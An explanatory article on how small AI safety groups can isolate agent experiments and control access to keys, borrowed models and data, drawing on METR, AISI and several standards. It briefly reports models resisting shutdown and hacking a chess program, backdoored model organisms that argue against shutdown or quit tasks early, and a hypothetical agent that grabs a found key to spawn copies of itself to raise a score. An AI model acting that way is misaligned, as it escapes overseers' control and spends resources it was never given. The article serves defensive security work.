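# Experiment isolation and access control in small independent AI safety research groups

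## What a small AI safety group has to protect

Independent AI safety groups study how AI systems might cause serious harm, working outside the companies that build the most capable models. Many are nonprofits with a handful of staff. Much of their work now involves agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Experiment isolation means running these agents, and the code around them, where a failure cannot spread to anything that matters. Access control means deciding which people and programs may use each machine, account and dataset, and configuring the computers to enforce those decisions. A large laboratory has specialists for both, but in a group of four or five people the work is likely to go to whoever has time.

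Isolation is more pressing in AI safety research than in most academic computing because researchers are often studying misbehaviour. Palisade Research (2025), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what agents do when their instructions and goals conflict. It found that some leading models resist shutdown against explicit instructions, and that they sometimes cheat at chess by hacking the program that runs the game.

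Other researchers train the misbehaviour into a model and call the result a "model organism", by analogy with the laboratory mouse. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five small add-ons to Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, each trained to produce one fault. One makes the model argue against shutting down or replacing an AI system. Another makes it stop after completing between a quarter and 60% of a list of tasks. The faults are mild, and each appears only when the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message) suggests that oversight is low. A colleague who borrows such a model and tries it under an ordinary prompt will probably see nothing wrong.

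Some groups also have access that the public does not. METR, a nonprofit that measures what agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), OpenAI let Owain Evans and his coauthors fine-tune its models with the safety filters off. Such access would attract thieves as well as researchers, because it allows things that public access does not.

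### Few people, valuable access

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 67 active organisations work on technical AI safety, with 604 full-time-equivalent staff, or about nine each. The headcounts are rough because they come from team pages, LinkedIn and the compiler's judgement. They also include the safety teams of large laboratories, such as 30 staff at Google DeepMind, so the typical independent group probably has fewer than nine.

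Geodesic Research, in Cambridge, England, is one example of a small group. It asked donors for $450,000 to cover six months, with about $330,000 for three researchers and $120,000 for one person to run operations. The budget had no line for security. For the first quarter of 2026, the group also had roughly $500,000 worth of computing time from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and it said its bottleneck was staffing rather than computing. It has since announced a larger grant, two new researchers and four more openings. It runs its work on Isambard, a supercomputer it shares with other British research organisations.

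Aether, a London group that studies the safety of agents, reported about $200,000 for all salaries and expenses up to December 2025 (Aether, 2025). Apart Research, with eight full-time staff, sought $954,800 for about twelve months. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* allocates 73% of that to pay and 16% to a budget category that covers laboratory infrastructure, research software and conference travel, and would presumably have to cover security tools too.

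METR is much larger than these groups. It lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy people, and its *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Yet it hired a security lead only after two incidents that spring, in one of which attackers stole an API key, as METR (2026) disclosed in a security update. Until then it had combined its own controls with advice from outside experts. Money and headcount don't fully determine whether a group has dedicated security staff, though, since Apollo Research's *Team* page lists a chief information security officer among only about twenty people. But nonprofits in general spend only a very small part of their budgets on security staff and tools, according to Leimgruber and Lazar (2026) in *Breaking the machine*, a chapter for a United Nations crime research institute.

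METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows what borrowed access to unreleased models requires. Each model has an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can see what it produces. Staff sign in with phishing-resistant authentication (the FIDO2 standard), and most services accept logins only from devices that METR has approved in advance. These measures include an information barrier, which is a rule, enforced by the systems, that keeps sensitive material from staff who do not need it. A group of four can easily copy the sign-in rules but will struggle with the barrier, since the one person who understands the cluster may also run the evaluation and answer the funder. Its members may well share one cloud account and work on their own laptops, so the systems cannot tell one person's work from another's.

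### The basic terms

Suppose a group of five rents a cloud machine to run agents overnight. The code, models and agents on it are a research workload, meaning they run for an experiment and may fail or misbehave. Production is whatever others rely on or the group cannot easily rebuild, such as its public website, the shared database of results and staff email. The distinction depends on use rather than hardware, so a laptop is part of both if someone tests an agent on it in the morning and answers email on it in the afternoon.

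A credential is anything that proves the right to use a system, such as a password, an SSH key or an API key. An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to a remote machine. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid or restricted service, such as a model, on behalf of the key's owner. With a plain API key, the service usually checks only the string, so anyone with a copy can spend the owner's money and use the owner's permissions.

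The group might put its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code or agent inside it can read, change or contact. Limiting network access matters as much as limiting file access. An agent that cannot alter files outside its sandbox can still send a secret to a website if egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox, is unrestricted.

Least privilege is the rule that each person, program and agent gets only the access its task needs. The US Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for research teams in the department's Genesis Mission, applies the rule by recommending that teams start with read-only access and assume a coding agent will read or write any file it can find. This assumption is useful because the group then doesn't have to predict what the agent will look for.

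A control fails open when it grants access because a check has broken. For example, a login page might check with an outside service whether a visitor belongs to the group. If the service does not respond, a safe page denies access, but a page that fails open lets the visitor in. The fault is hard to spot because the page still works for legitimate users. METR's stolen key came from a machine whose login check had failed open.

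### Three sources of harm, one key

Suppose a researcher in the invented group takes a common shortcut and saves an API key on the experiment machine. The key has no spending limit and works for the group's whole account, including a model without safeguards that a company has lent the group.

An outsider might steal the key to the lent model. For example, a thief could try a password that the researcher also used on a shopping site, get into the machine, copy the key and sell access to the model.

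The agent might also go beyond its task. For example, the researcher asks it to raise a score on a programming test by morning, and it reaches its limit on model calls at 2 a.m. It then finds the key in a configuration file and uses it to start twenty copies of itself. The agent could do this without any hostility, because the key was available and helped it raise the score.

Staff can also cause the damage by mistake. The researcher uploads the project folder, with the key still in it, to a public code repository so that a collaborator can check the analysis. Third Bit's *Security*, a guide for research software projects, advises treating any such key as compromised immediately, because automated scanners monitor public repositories.

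The three stories have different culprits, or none, but the damage in each is serious because the key was within reach and had broad permissions. If the machine's key worked for only one public model, had a $50 spending limit and expired the next day, each incident would be a nuisance. The group can make that change without first agreeing on how likely agents are to misbehave, which AI safety researchers dispute. This seems to be the best argument for starting with access when time is short.

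A key with narrow permissions does not help if a researcher types the staff email password into a fake login page or publishes confidential results by hand. It also does not stop a departing collaborator from copying data while they still have legitimate access. According to Third Bit, such insiders are rarer than opportunistic outsiders but more damaging because they know the systems.

Third Bit also says that research projects face almost exclusively casual, untargeted threats, and that most failures come from a reused password, a bad click or excess access. It gives no counts, but the claim is believable for research software in general. Groups with borrowed models probably face targeted attacks too. In May 2026 attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to phish its staff. METR learned from a tip that it was already a target, apparently of hackers who were after money.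 METR thinks they may have wanted access to frontier models. A group without such access is a less attractive target, although a key that can buy model time can be resold wherever it comes from.

### Enforced limits and written ones

Department of Energy guidance requires authorization to be enforced outside the model, by an application, operating system, database or similar service that denies whatever the rules do not allow. The department writes that "A prompt such as 'never delete files' is not an access control." The same applies to a prompt telling the invented group's agent never to use keys that it finds, which is many people's first instinct.

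A prompt is text that the model processes along with everything else it reads, including web pages and messages from strangers, and it makes particular actions more or less likely. An enforced limit acts later, on the request the model has already produced. If the operating system doesn't give the agent permission to delete a folder, the deletion fails regardless of the model's reasoning. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the line between a model's decision and the resulting event in the world the "execution boundary", and treats it as the only place where enforcement is possible.

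*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared telling a model not to use certain tools with removing those tools from its view. It tested three models in adversarial scenarios, such as a message from a supposed chief financial officer ordering an override. When the models could see the forbidden tools, they chose them in 48 to 68% of scenarios, even when explicitly told not to. Scenarios that faked authority had the highest violation rate, up to 96%. Adding an allowlist (a list of what is permitted, with everything else refused) to the prompt reduced violations to between 4 and 37%, depending on the model. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the tool list, violations fell to zero.

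That zero follows from the design, since a model cannot pick a tool that never reaches it, and it covers only tools that come from the filtered list. An agent with a general command line can often use that one permitted tool to do what a dozen forbidden ones would have done. The high rates also come from scenarios built to provoke violations, so they do not predict the rate in an ordinary overnight run. The findings that carry over are that the most effective written rule still left some violations, and that how many it left varied from model to model with no reliable link to general ability.

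A second weakness of written rules is that even an obedient agent may lack the facts it needs to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that models that were not told the organisation's policy broke it in 54 to 59 of 60 test cases. Adding the organisation's general rules to the prompt, without details about particular people and files, reduced violations inconsistently, and the problem remained. For example, an agent cannot reliably follow the rule "Do not send unreleased results to outsiders" if it cannot tell which addresses belong to outsiders.

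Prompts are still useful. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" enforcement, but applies that criticism only to rules concrete enough for software to check. File permissions can't stop a model from flattering its user, and for vague aims like that one, the only methods available are unreliable ones. Prompts can also help a good deal with dangerous conduct. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites evidence that a system prompt, together with the software that companies wrap around a released model, can cut the measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and adds that such controls "lower a rate". If an agent misused a key in one run out of a hundred, a hundredfold cut would still leave one in ten thousand, and an evaluation team can do that many runs quickly.

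Sage, a small nonprofit, runs AI Village, where several agents have computers, a group chat and a goal that changes from time to time. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was "Do random acts of kindness", and the agents emailed strangers. One thank-you email went to Rob Pike, a well-known software engineer, who was furious; the programmer Simon Willison traced the incident on his blog. According to Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI*, Sage responded by adding a line to the prompt telling the agents not to send unsolicited email.

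That is a written limit, and Sage could have used an enforced one. A mail server can refuse every address that is not on an allowlist, and the Department of Energy lists sending email among the actions that should require a person's approval. Sage had a reason to hesitate, because an allowlist restricts the behavior it can observe. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* quotes its director, Adam Binksmith, defending the project to critics by pointing to the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. But Sage could have preserved most of the experiment by allowing email only to volunteers who had agreed to receive it, and the agents could not then have emailed Pike.

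### How little is public

The AI Village emails became known because a famous recipient complained, and METR's incidents because METR chose to publish them. There is hardly any public record of security failures at groups the size of Geodesic or Aether, but that does not mean such failures are rare. METR had monitoring across its platforms and still missed heavy use of its stolen key for weeks. A group in which nobody reads the logs could miss such a theft entirely, and one that did notice would have to weigh disclosing it against the risk of losing the confidence of its funders and of the companies that lend it models.

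Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from larger bodies (funded companies, government institutes and the big laboratories). In written testimony to the US Senate on agent incidents in September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, singled out a case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Such cases serve here as analogies. They are good evidence of how failures happen, because an agent can read an accessible key just as easily on a rented machine in Cambridge as in a large company's data centre. They provide little evidence of how often small groups suffer such failures, and they can also mislead about remedies. After the attacks, METR first turned off nearly everything that faced the public until it knew what had happened. It then engaged consultants for further testing, built a separate environment for its public services and hired a security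 lead. A group of four could afford only the first step.

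## Deciding how much protection each thing needs

A group that cannot carry out METR's full response has to choose where to put its few hours of security work. One way is to list what the group holds, sort the list by sensitivity and set rules for each class. Six people can probably finish a first version in an afternoon, and they may well find something everyone had forgotten, such as a former intern's login.

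A spreadsheet is enough, with one row for each key, dataset, website, set of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or other item. Useful columns are where the copies are, who can open them, who lent the item, and the most the group could lose through it. Transcripts, the saved records of what a model and its tools did during a run, can be as sensitive as the model that produced them, but they are easy to leave out because the software writes them automatically.

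### METR's four categories

In its security update, METR sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive. Each of the middle two categories includes both a kind of data and the credentials that would let someone produce more of it.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Whatever METR exposes to the public, such as published transcripts and evaluation results | None listed |
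| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results that involve only public models and public information; outputs of public models, such as agent transcripts | API keys for public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or ones that include hidden chain-of-thought | API keys for hidden chain-of-thought, non-public models or models without production safeguards |
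| 4. Highly sensitive information | Intellectual property and business information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

Chain-of-thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Companies often hide the full text from customers, partly to make the model harder to copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, counts chain-of-thought among the outputs that could help a competitor build a replica of the model.

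METR calls the scheme simplified and rules on some borderline cases. A public model with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of the prompts and answers, stays in category 2. A public model with its safeguards disabled goes into category 3, and so does a model to which a government restricts access. Two keys for the same model can therefore belong in different categories, so a group needs to record each key's settings as well as the model's name.

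METR puts information barriers around categories 3 and 4 and tries not to slow down work in categories 1 and 2. A researcher with an idea to test on a public model should be able to start at once. This kind of work is probably most of what small groups do, so strict rules there would take up the most time for the least protection.

However, the categories rank things by what a leak would reveal, and some things that reveal nothing are still expensive to lose. In March 2026, attackers took a category 2 key from METR and used it to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR had received the credits for free, but the same loss could bankrupt a group that pays its own bills, so the spreadsheet needs a column for the largest possible loss. Researchers can keep using category 2 keys without asking anyone, as long as each key has a spending limit wherever the provider offers one.

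### Barriers, codenames and who may see what

In February 2026, METR described a second scheme, which has six confidentiality levels and covers funding, policy work and relationships with AI companies as well as models. The most restricted level is for facts about unreleased models, including their capabilities, the evaluation timetable and the developer's name. Only the researchers directly involved may know these. More of the staff can see METR's own methods, tasks and infrastructure, and METR eventually publishes much of that work.

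METR enforces the barrier with several controls besides the limit on who can see a model's output. METR's agent code is public, and core staff can open its analysis code, but for each evaluation METR makes a secret copy of both that only the people on that evaluation can open. This is sensible because working code soon fills up with model names, trial prompts and half-finished results. Chat channels and documents have their confidentiality level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document outside METR without first marking it as shareable.

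Staff use the codenames, such as "playful-panda", out of habit, even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean, and they call its developer "playful-panda lab". This takes almost no effort and protects against an overheard conversation or a glimpsed screen. It does little against somebody who can open the transcripts, where a model may well name its maker, so codenames are no substitute for restricting access to the files.

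METR also warns its staff about leaks that file permissions can't prevent. The title of a calendar event may appear on the display outside a meeting room. Telling an outsider that METR does not have access to a model also reveals information, because refusing to comment on the next model then suggests that METR has access to it. Betting on a prediction market about a model's release could expose inside knowledge. A group of four in a shared office has all of these problems and can deal with them in one conversation.

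All these controls depend on files being in the right class. METR later found that some category 3 outputs had ended up in a database meant only for category 2.

### What METR's auditor attested

An outsider who reads METR's description of its controls has to trust that it is accurate. SOC 2, an American auditing standard, addresses this problem by having an accounting firm examine an organisation's controls and give a written opinion that customers and partners can rely on. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* contains such an opinion, which the firm Insight Assurance signed in December 2025. The opinion covers only security, although the standard also has criteria for matters such as privacy and availability.

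The auditor's report on METR is a Type I report, so it covers only the design of the controls on a single date, in this case 1 August 2025. The auditor concluded that METR had accurately described its platform for running evaluations, and that the controls would meet the security criteria if they operated effectively. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period, usually several months. For example, METR's procedures give it three days to remove a departing employee's access. The Type I opinion supports the claim that this procedure existed and was reasonable, but it is not evidence that METR removed access on time when the last employee left.

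The audit was also narrow in scope, leaving out Amazon's cloud service, on which the platform runs, and METR's developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. The theft of March 2026, seven months later, began on a researcher's personal cloud machine, which was apparently outside the audited platform. The auditor could therefore have been right on every point even if the audit did nothing to prevent the theft. These exclusions matter more for a small group than for METR, because a small group does most of its work on the sort of machine the audit left out.

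SOC 2 has no standard fee, since each audit firm sets its own price, and for a group of six the staff time might be the larger cost. METR's list of controls includes annual risk assessments, annual briefings of the board on security and a written policy for nearly everything. But the list is public, and several items on it cost a small group almost nothing to copy:

- reviewing everyone's access each quarter
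- installing critical security updates within three days
- having someone other than the author approve each change to production.

The same document has a third way of sorting data, into public, internal, company and collaborator data. Collaborator data is defined by who supplied it, and METR commits to protecting it at least as well as its own legal documents and salary records. METR has used short retention periods, codenames and encryption for such data. Most small groups could immediately adopt the rule that anything lent to them gets at least as much protection as their own most private files.

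### Standards that a small group might adopt

**Cyber Essentials** is the cheapest of the outside standards and the only one here designed with very small organisations in mind. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, sets its requirements in *Cyber Essentials* (2026). It covers five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. The applicant completes a self-assessment, an assessor reviews it, and the certificate lasts for a year. According to *Cyber security for business*, a guide for firms in Northern Ireland, the version in force since 27 April 2026 keeps the five controls but tightens the rules on cloud services and sign-in.

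The stricter rules suit AI safety groups, which tend to keep everything in the cloud. The certification company Forensic Control (2026) explains that applicants can no longer leave cloud services out of the assessment, and that they fail automatically if a service offers multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and even one user has not switched it on.

For an organisation with up to nine staff, the fee is £320 plus VAT. In *The 320 Pound Myth*, Bassill calls this price accurate but misleading, and estimates that it is typically under 5% of the first-year cost for a business that has never dealt with security formally. That would put the total above £6,400, mostly for repairs, equipment, licences, advice and time. A group whose members already have well-maintained laptops will probably pay much less. Cyber Essentials Plus, a higher level, adds an independent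 technical audit. Forensic Control charges organisations with up to nine users £1,350 plus VAT for this audit.

The scheme covers ordinary office computing. It would probably have caught a shared password or an unpatched laptop, but none of its five controls deals with containing agents or sorting research data, so a group can pass it and still run an agent within reach of the group's most valuable key.

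**RAND's security levels** address a very different danger, the theft of the most capable models' weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and defines five levels by the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets at random. Level 3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are for cyber operations by capable states, with level 5 reserved for the top-priority operations of the strongest states.

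These levels are useful to a small group mainly for describing attackers. The hackers who probed METR in May 2026 were persistent and had chosen their target, so they probably belong between levels 2 and 3. The measures RAND recommends suit small groups poorly. RAND assumes that weights take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice, but an add-on to a small open model may fit in an email attachment. RAND also recommends interfaces that let staff use a model without copying its weights, reasoning that most uses don't require reading them freely, but research that retrains a model or inspects its internals often does. RAND deliberately leaves out the misuse of legitimate keys, which is the more likely problem for a group that uses models over the internet.

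**RUSI's framework** comes closest to the position of a small evaluator, because it concerns outsiders to whom a company has lent access. It grew out of three workshops in late 2025 and consultation with 39 experts in all, with funding from Google. Hurel and colleagues name seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
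- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended.

They then rate each risk as high, medium or low for different types of access. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative. For evaluation data and results, the only risk they rate as high is accidental exposure, so a small group might best spend its first hour checking where transcripts end up.

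The paper also proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls for every risk on this list except tampering, and makes the developer responsible for all the technical ones. This helps a group of four, which can ask the company that lends it a model for a key that expires automatically and works only for the agreed tests. Other proposals would be harder on small groups. Hurel and colleagues want security screening of evaluators' staff and a mandatory assessment of each evaluator's security before it gets access. They don't estimate the cost of either, and they found no shared international standard for such an assessment. A Cyber Essentials certificate might help a group's case, but a developer might not accept it.

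RUSI takes its levels of access from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access extends to the weights. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluations more accurate, and that companies can probably manage the added risk with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts that disable themselves and logs of everything an evaluator does.

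For a small group, the level of access determines which of these standards matter. With black-box access, the weights stay with the developer, and the group has to guard only an API key and some transcripts. If a developer sent over the weights of an unreleased model, the group would have to secure them itself, which is the problem RAND addresses, and a handful of people with rented machines could not hope to solve it. They would do better to ask to work inside the developer's systems.

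Much less of the **International Network's guidance** is about security. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). The Network's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, but it covers how to measure models with automatically graded tests and excludes evaluations of agents. It advises evaluators to disable internet access where a test doesn't need it and to sandbox carefully, mainly so that models can't cheat.

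The Network recommends that evaluators keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, because a score alone can hide a faulty test. These logs create work for whoever looks after security. METR, however, has protected collaborators' data by keeping it only for a short time. A group that evaluates a borrowed model should agree with the lender beforehand on how long it will keep the transcripts and where.

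A small British group would benefit most from Cyber Essentials for its laptops and accounts. It can use RUSI's controls as an agenda for talks with any company that lends it a model. SOC 2 can wait until a partner requires it.

### An example with six people

Suppose a group has four researchers, an engineer and an operations manager. It holds keys for several public models. A company has given it black-box access to an unreleased model for a month. It has also trained add-ons that make an open model misbehave, and it runs a public website of results.

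The **keys for public models** belong in METR's category 2, along with the models' transcripts and any unpublished results. All six people can use them freely, within spending limits.

The **unreleased model** needs two entries. The key and everything the model writes are category 3. The planned release date, which probably arrived in the same email as the key, is category 4. Only the two researchers doing the evaluation get the key and the folder of transcripts, and the other two lose very little by this. The model also gets a codename. The engineer is harder to exclude, because whoever administers the cloud account can usually grant themselves access to any folder in it. A group of six can't easily remove that power, but it can have the system notify a second person whenever someone changes the transcript folder's permissions. The group should also tell the lender that the engineer, in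 practice, has access too.

Everything on the **website** is category 1, but the login that changes the site needs more protection. Somebody who stole it could publish false results under the group's name or plant malicious code for visitors. METR's summary lists no credentials under category 1, and a group that copies it literally could overlook this one. Two people should hold the login, and agents should not have it.

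The **weights trained to misbehave** are the hardest to place, because METR's four categories don't include models that a group trains itself. These weights pose two dangers, the first being that an outsider obtains them. If the add-on merely makes a public model abandon its tasks halfway through, a thief gains almost nothing, and category 2 is enough. RAND similarly sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. If the training removed the model's refusal to help with weapons, the add-on is comparable to a model whose safeguards are off and belongs in category 3. A determined outsider can often strip the refusals from the same open model without the group's help, but a restricted folder takes so little effort to set up that it is worth using anyway.

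The other danger is that a colleague runs the weights without knowing what they are. Confidentiality rules don't prevent this and may make it more likely, because fewer people will know about the add-on and recognise it. The group should label these add-ons conspicuously, name the fault in the file name, keep a note beside the file describing what triggers the fault, and store them apart from the models that people use for everyday work.

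### The same group at two people and at thirty

| Item | Two people | Six people | Thirty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys for public models | A separate key for each project, with a spending limit | The same, open to everyone | A central service issues access and records who used what |
| Unreleased model | Both people see everything; other agents and collaborators see nothing | Two named researchers, a codename and a restricted folder | A separate team for each model, with a quarterly review of access |
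| Weights trained to misbehave | A warning in the file name and a note on the trigger | The same, in separate storage | A register of models, with a named owner for each |
| Login for the website | Both people hold it | Two people hold it | A few publishers hold it, and a second person approves each change |

In a group of two, a barrier between colleagues makes no sense, because each has to be able to take over if the other falls ill. For the same reason, the group can't follow every rule for large organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, wrote its *Issue Brief* for companies like its members. The *Issue Brief* recommends that security-critical tasks require two or more administrators to act together. In a group of two, one person's illness would then stop the work.

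Barriers between programs still make sense when two researchers keep no secrets from each other. They may have twenty agents running at once, and an agent cleaning data from a public model doesn't need the key to the unreleased one. The researchers can give each project its own user account on the machine, so that the operating system keeps its agents out of other projects' files. If a lender's conditions include formal screening or regular audits, the researchers may have to turn the loan down.

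At about thirty people, roughly METR's size when its auditor examined it, no one can remember who has access to what, and people change projects or leave without everybody noticing. The group then needs quarterly access reviews and a deadline for removing leavers' access. It may also be testing models from several competing companies. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for more than one developer could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, so each model needs its own barrier instead of a single one around all "sensitive work". By then, partners will expect evidence as well as assurances, and the group will have enough people to share the work of producing it.

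## Isolating an experiment from the host machine and from other runs

Separate user accounts keep one project's agents out of another project's files, but the agents still share an operating system and usually a network. Each run can also leave something behind that changes the next. Stronger isolation takes longer to set up and sometimes breaks software, so a group has to decide how much each experiment needs. AISI publishes guidance on that decision and free software for implementing it.

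### Tooling, host and network

The software is Inspect, a model evaluation framework that AISI made public in May 2024. Inspect sends each of a researcher's test problems, or samples, to the model, runs the model's tool calls, scores the result and keeps a log. METR has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research switched to it from an in-house framework after a three-month trial, according to AISI's announcement of its Engineering Playbook.

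The Playbook is an open guide to the infrastructure around an evaluation, divided into five layers: Evaluate, Isolate, Connect (auditing and controlling the cost of calls to model providers), Run (the researcher's machine, data and computing) and Scale (hosting the largest open models). AISI wrote it for individual researchers as well as institutions, so a small group can use the Isolate layer without needing supercomputers.

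AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) describes a protocol that classifies isolation by giving an experiment a level on each of three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. The host axis covers how well the sandbox keeps the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. The network axis covers which other systems the model can contact, up to the whole internet. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) base their comparison of sandboxes on the combination T0.H2.N2. They describe this as one operator running untrusted code, such as Python from an agent, on infrastructure the operator trusts. Most small groups are in this situation.

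Setting the axes separately helps because an experiment can be strict on one and relaxed on another. A model that answers multiple-choice questions has no tools, so it needs no containment on the host. An agent that compares prices on live websites needs the internet but no command line. An agent that tries to break out of a container, as in some AISI tests, needs the strongest host isolation available.

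At AISI, a senior person who answers for the risk and a technical lead decide the isolation level case by case. In a group of six, one person may hold both roles and also be in a hurry for the results. Discussing the decision for ten minutes with a colleague who has no stake in the experiment would restore some of the independence that AISI gets from having two roles.

Tooling is the easiest axis to tighten, but AISI notes that it is hard to predict which tools a long task will need. Researchers therefore tend to give the model a command line, and protection then depends on host isolation.

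### From no sandbox to a separate machine

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls memory, files and devices. Other programs must request access to these through system calls, and code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. A container is an isolated set of processes that has its own files but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host.

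| Option | Shared with the host | Cost | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Everything the researcher can open | None | Tests in which the model only writes text |
| Separate user account | Kernel, network, installed software, any file open to all users | Minutes to set up, no loss of speed | Simple tools, with backups of the files |
| Container | Kernel | A few hours to learn, almost no loss of speed | Routine tasks with public models, on a machine that holds nothing valuable |
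| Container with gVisor | Kernel, but only through a program that answers most requests itself | One more installation, slower file access, some software fails | Most agent experiments, including ones that provoke misbehaviour |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | Processor, memory and hypervisor | A suitable host, more configuration, fixed memory | Hacking tasks and models without safeguards |
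| Separate physical machine | Only the network and whatever people plug in | Another computer, and wiping it afterwards | Escape tests, and risky work that needs a graphics processor |

Inspect's list of sandboxes includes an option named "local", but AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, describes it as the local file system with no sandbox. The agent's commands run as whoever started the evaluation, with access to that person's files and logins. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that Hawk, METR's platform, rejects "local" at every security level for this reason and offers no override. A small group could adopt the same rule. The only defensible use of "local" is inside a virtual machine that the group will delete afterwards, and even there the agent can reach the key Inspect uses to call the model.

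A separate user account protects against accidents, but it doesn't limit network access, and many files on an ordinary machine are readable by every user. *Sandlock* (2026) offers an option between an account and a container, using restrictions that Linux lets any user apply to their own programs. It aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, arguing that a container is excessive for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. The faster start matters when running millions of tiny snippets, but it is negligible for an agent that spends twenty minutes on a task.

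Docker is the usual software for running containers, and Inspect supports it without an extra package. Containers share the host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape, so a group that relies on containers has to install the host's security updates promptly. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features it needs, but AISI warns that this check does not cover missing security fixes.

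gVisor reduces this exposure. It's a program that sits between the container and the host and imitates a kernel. When the agent's code makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it, works out the answer itself where it can, and makes a much narrower range of requests to the real kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count 361 kinds of system call that Docker's standard filter always allows, against 84 for gVisor and 55 for Firecracker. Fewer kinds of request mean fewer places for a flaw to matter, although the count can't show how many flaws remain behind the requests that are left.

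gVisor slows most agents only slightly. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's system, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads became 20 to 40% slower. Compatibility is more likely to be a problem, because some software build tools depend on kernel details that gVisor imitates imperfectly. METR uses gVisor for its "strict" level wherever small virtual machines aren't in place, and a small group with a Linux server has good reason to make it the default too.

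Firecracker runs very small virtual machines, or microVMs. Amazon uses it for services that run customers' code, according to *SideKernel* (2026), which brings microVMs to coding agents on Mac laptops. *Tracekit Box* (2026) chose Firecracker as the strongest isolation option that starts quickly enough to give every job its own machine. Setting it up is the main inconvenience, because many cheap rented servers are themselves virtual machines and don't allow another one inside.

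The controls around a virtual machine can slow an experiment more than the virtual machine itself does. In METR's figures, a simple loop could start about 35 programs a second in one microVM configuration and about 410 in another. Both configurations used the same virtual machine, but the slower one waited for a record of each program before letting it start.

A group can also rent the sandbox. The *Inspect Sandboxes* package runs each sample on a cloud service, either Daytona or Modal, while Inspect stays on the researcher's laptop, so nobody has to maintain Docker or a cluster. Renting does not guarantee a virtual machine, though. The version of Daytona that Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed on their own server used ordinary containers. They also found that products adopt fixes to the underlying isolation software anywhere from the same day to more than 471 days later. A well-maintained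 container may be safer than a neglected microVM, so a buyer should ask what type of isolation a product uses and when it was last updated. A company that has lent the group a model may also object to a third party handling the model's output.

*Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, provisional guidance from a group at the University of Cambridge, describes a Docker product the group is trying out on laptops that gives a coding agent its own microVM. A researcher who uses a coding agent to write the experiment's scripts needs this protection too, because that agent runs alongside everything else on the laptop.

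On METR's platform, neither gVisor nor any of the microVMs can pass a graphics processor (GPU) through to the agent, so a sandbox that needs one runs as an ordinary container. Most small groups can avoid this problem because Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox. A model that the group hosts itself can use a GPU on one machine while its commands run in a sandbox without one. If the agent itself has to train a model, the simplest solution is a dedicated physical machine. That machine should not be on the office network, where the agent could reach the group's laptops.

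### Settings that weaken a container

A container with the wrong settings may protect the host hardly better than a user account. The main ones to look for are:

- privileged mode, which removes most of the restrictions on what the container can do to the host
- the Docker socket inside the container, a channel that gives its user control over Docker itself
- folders from the host that the container can write to
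- the host's devices, or its own network and process list
- extra Linux capabilities, which are separate pieces of the administrator's power
- a disabled system-call filter
- a login token for the cluster or cloud account.

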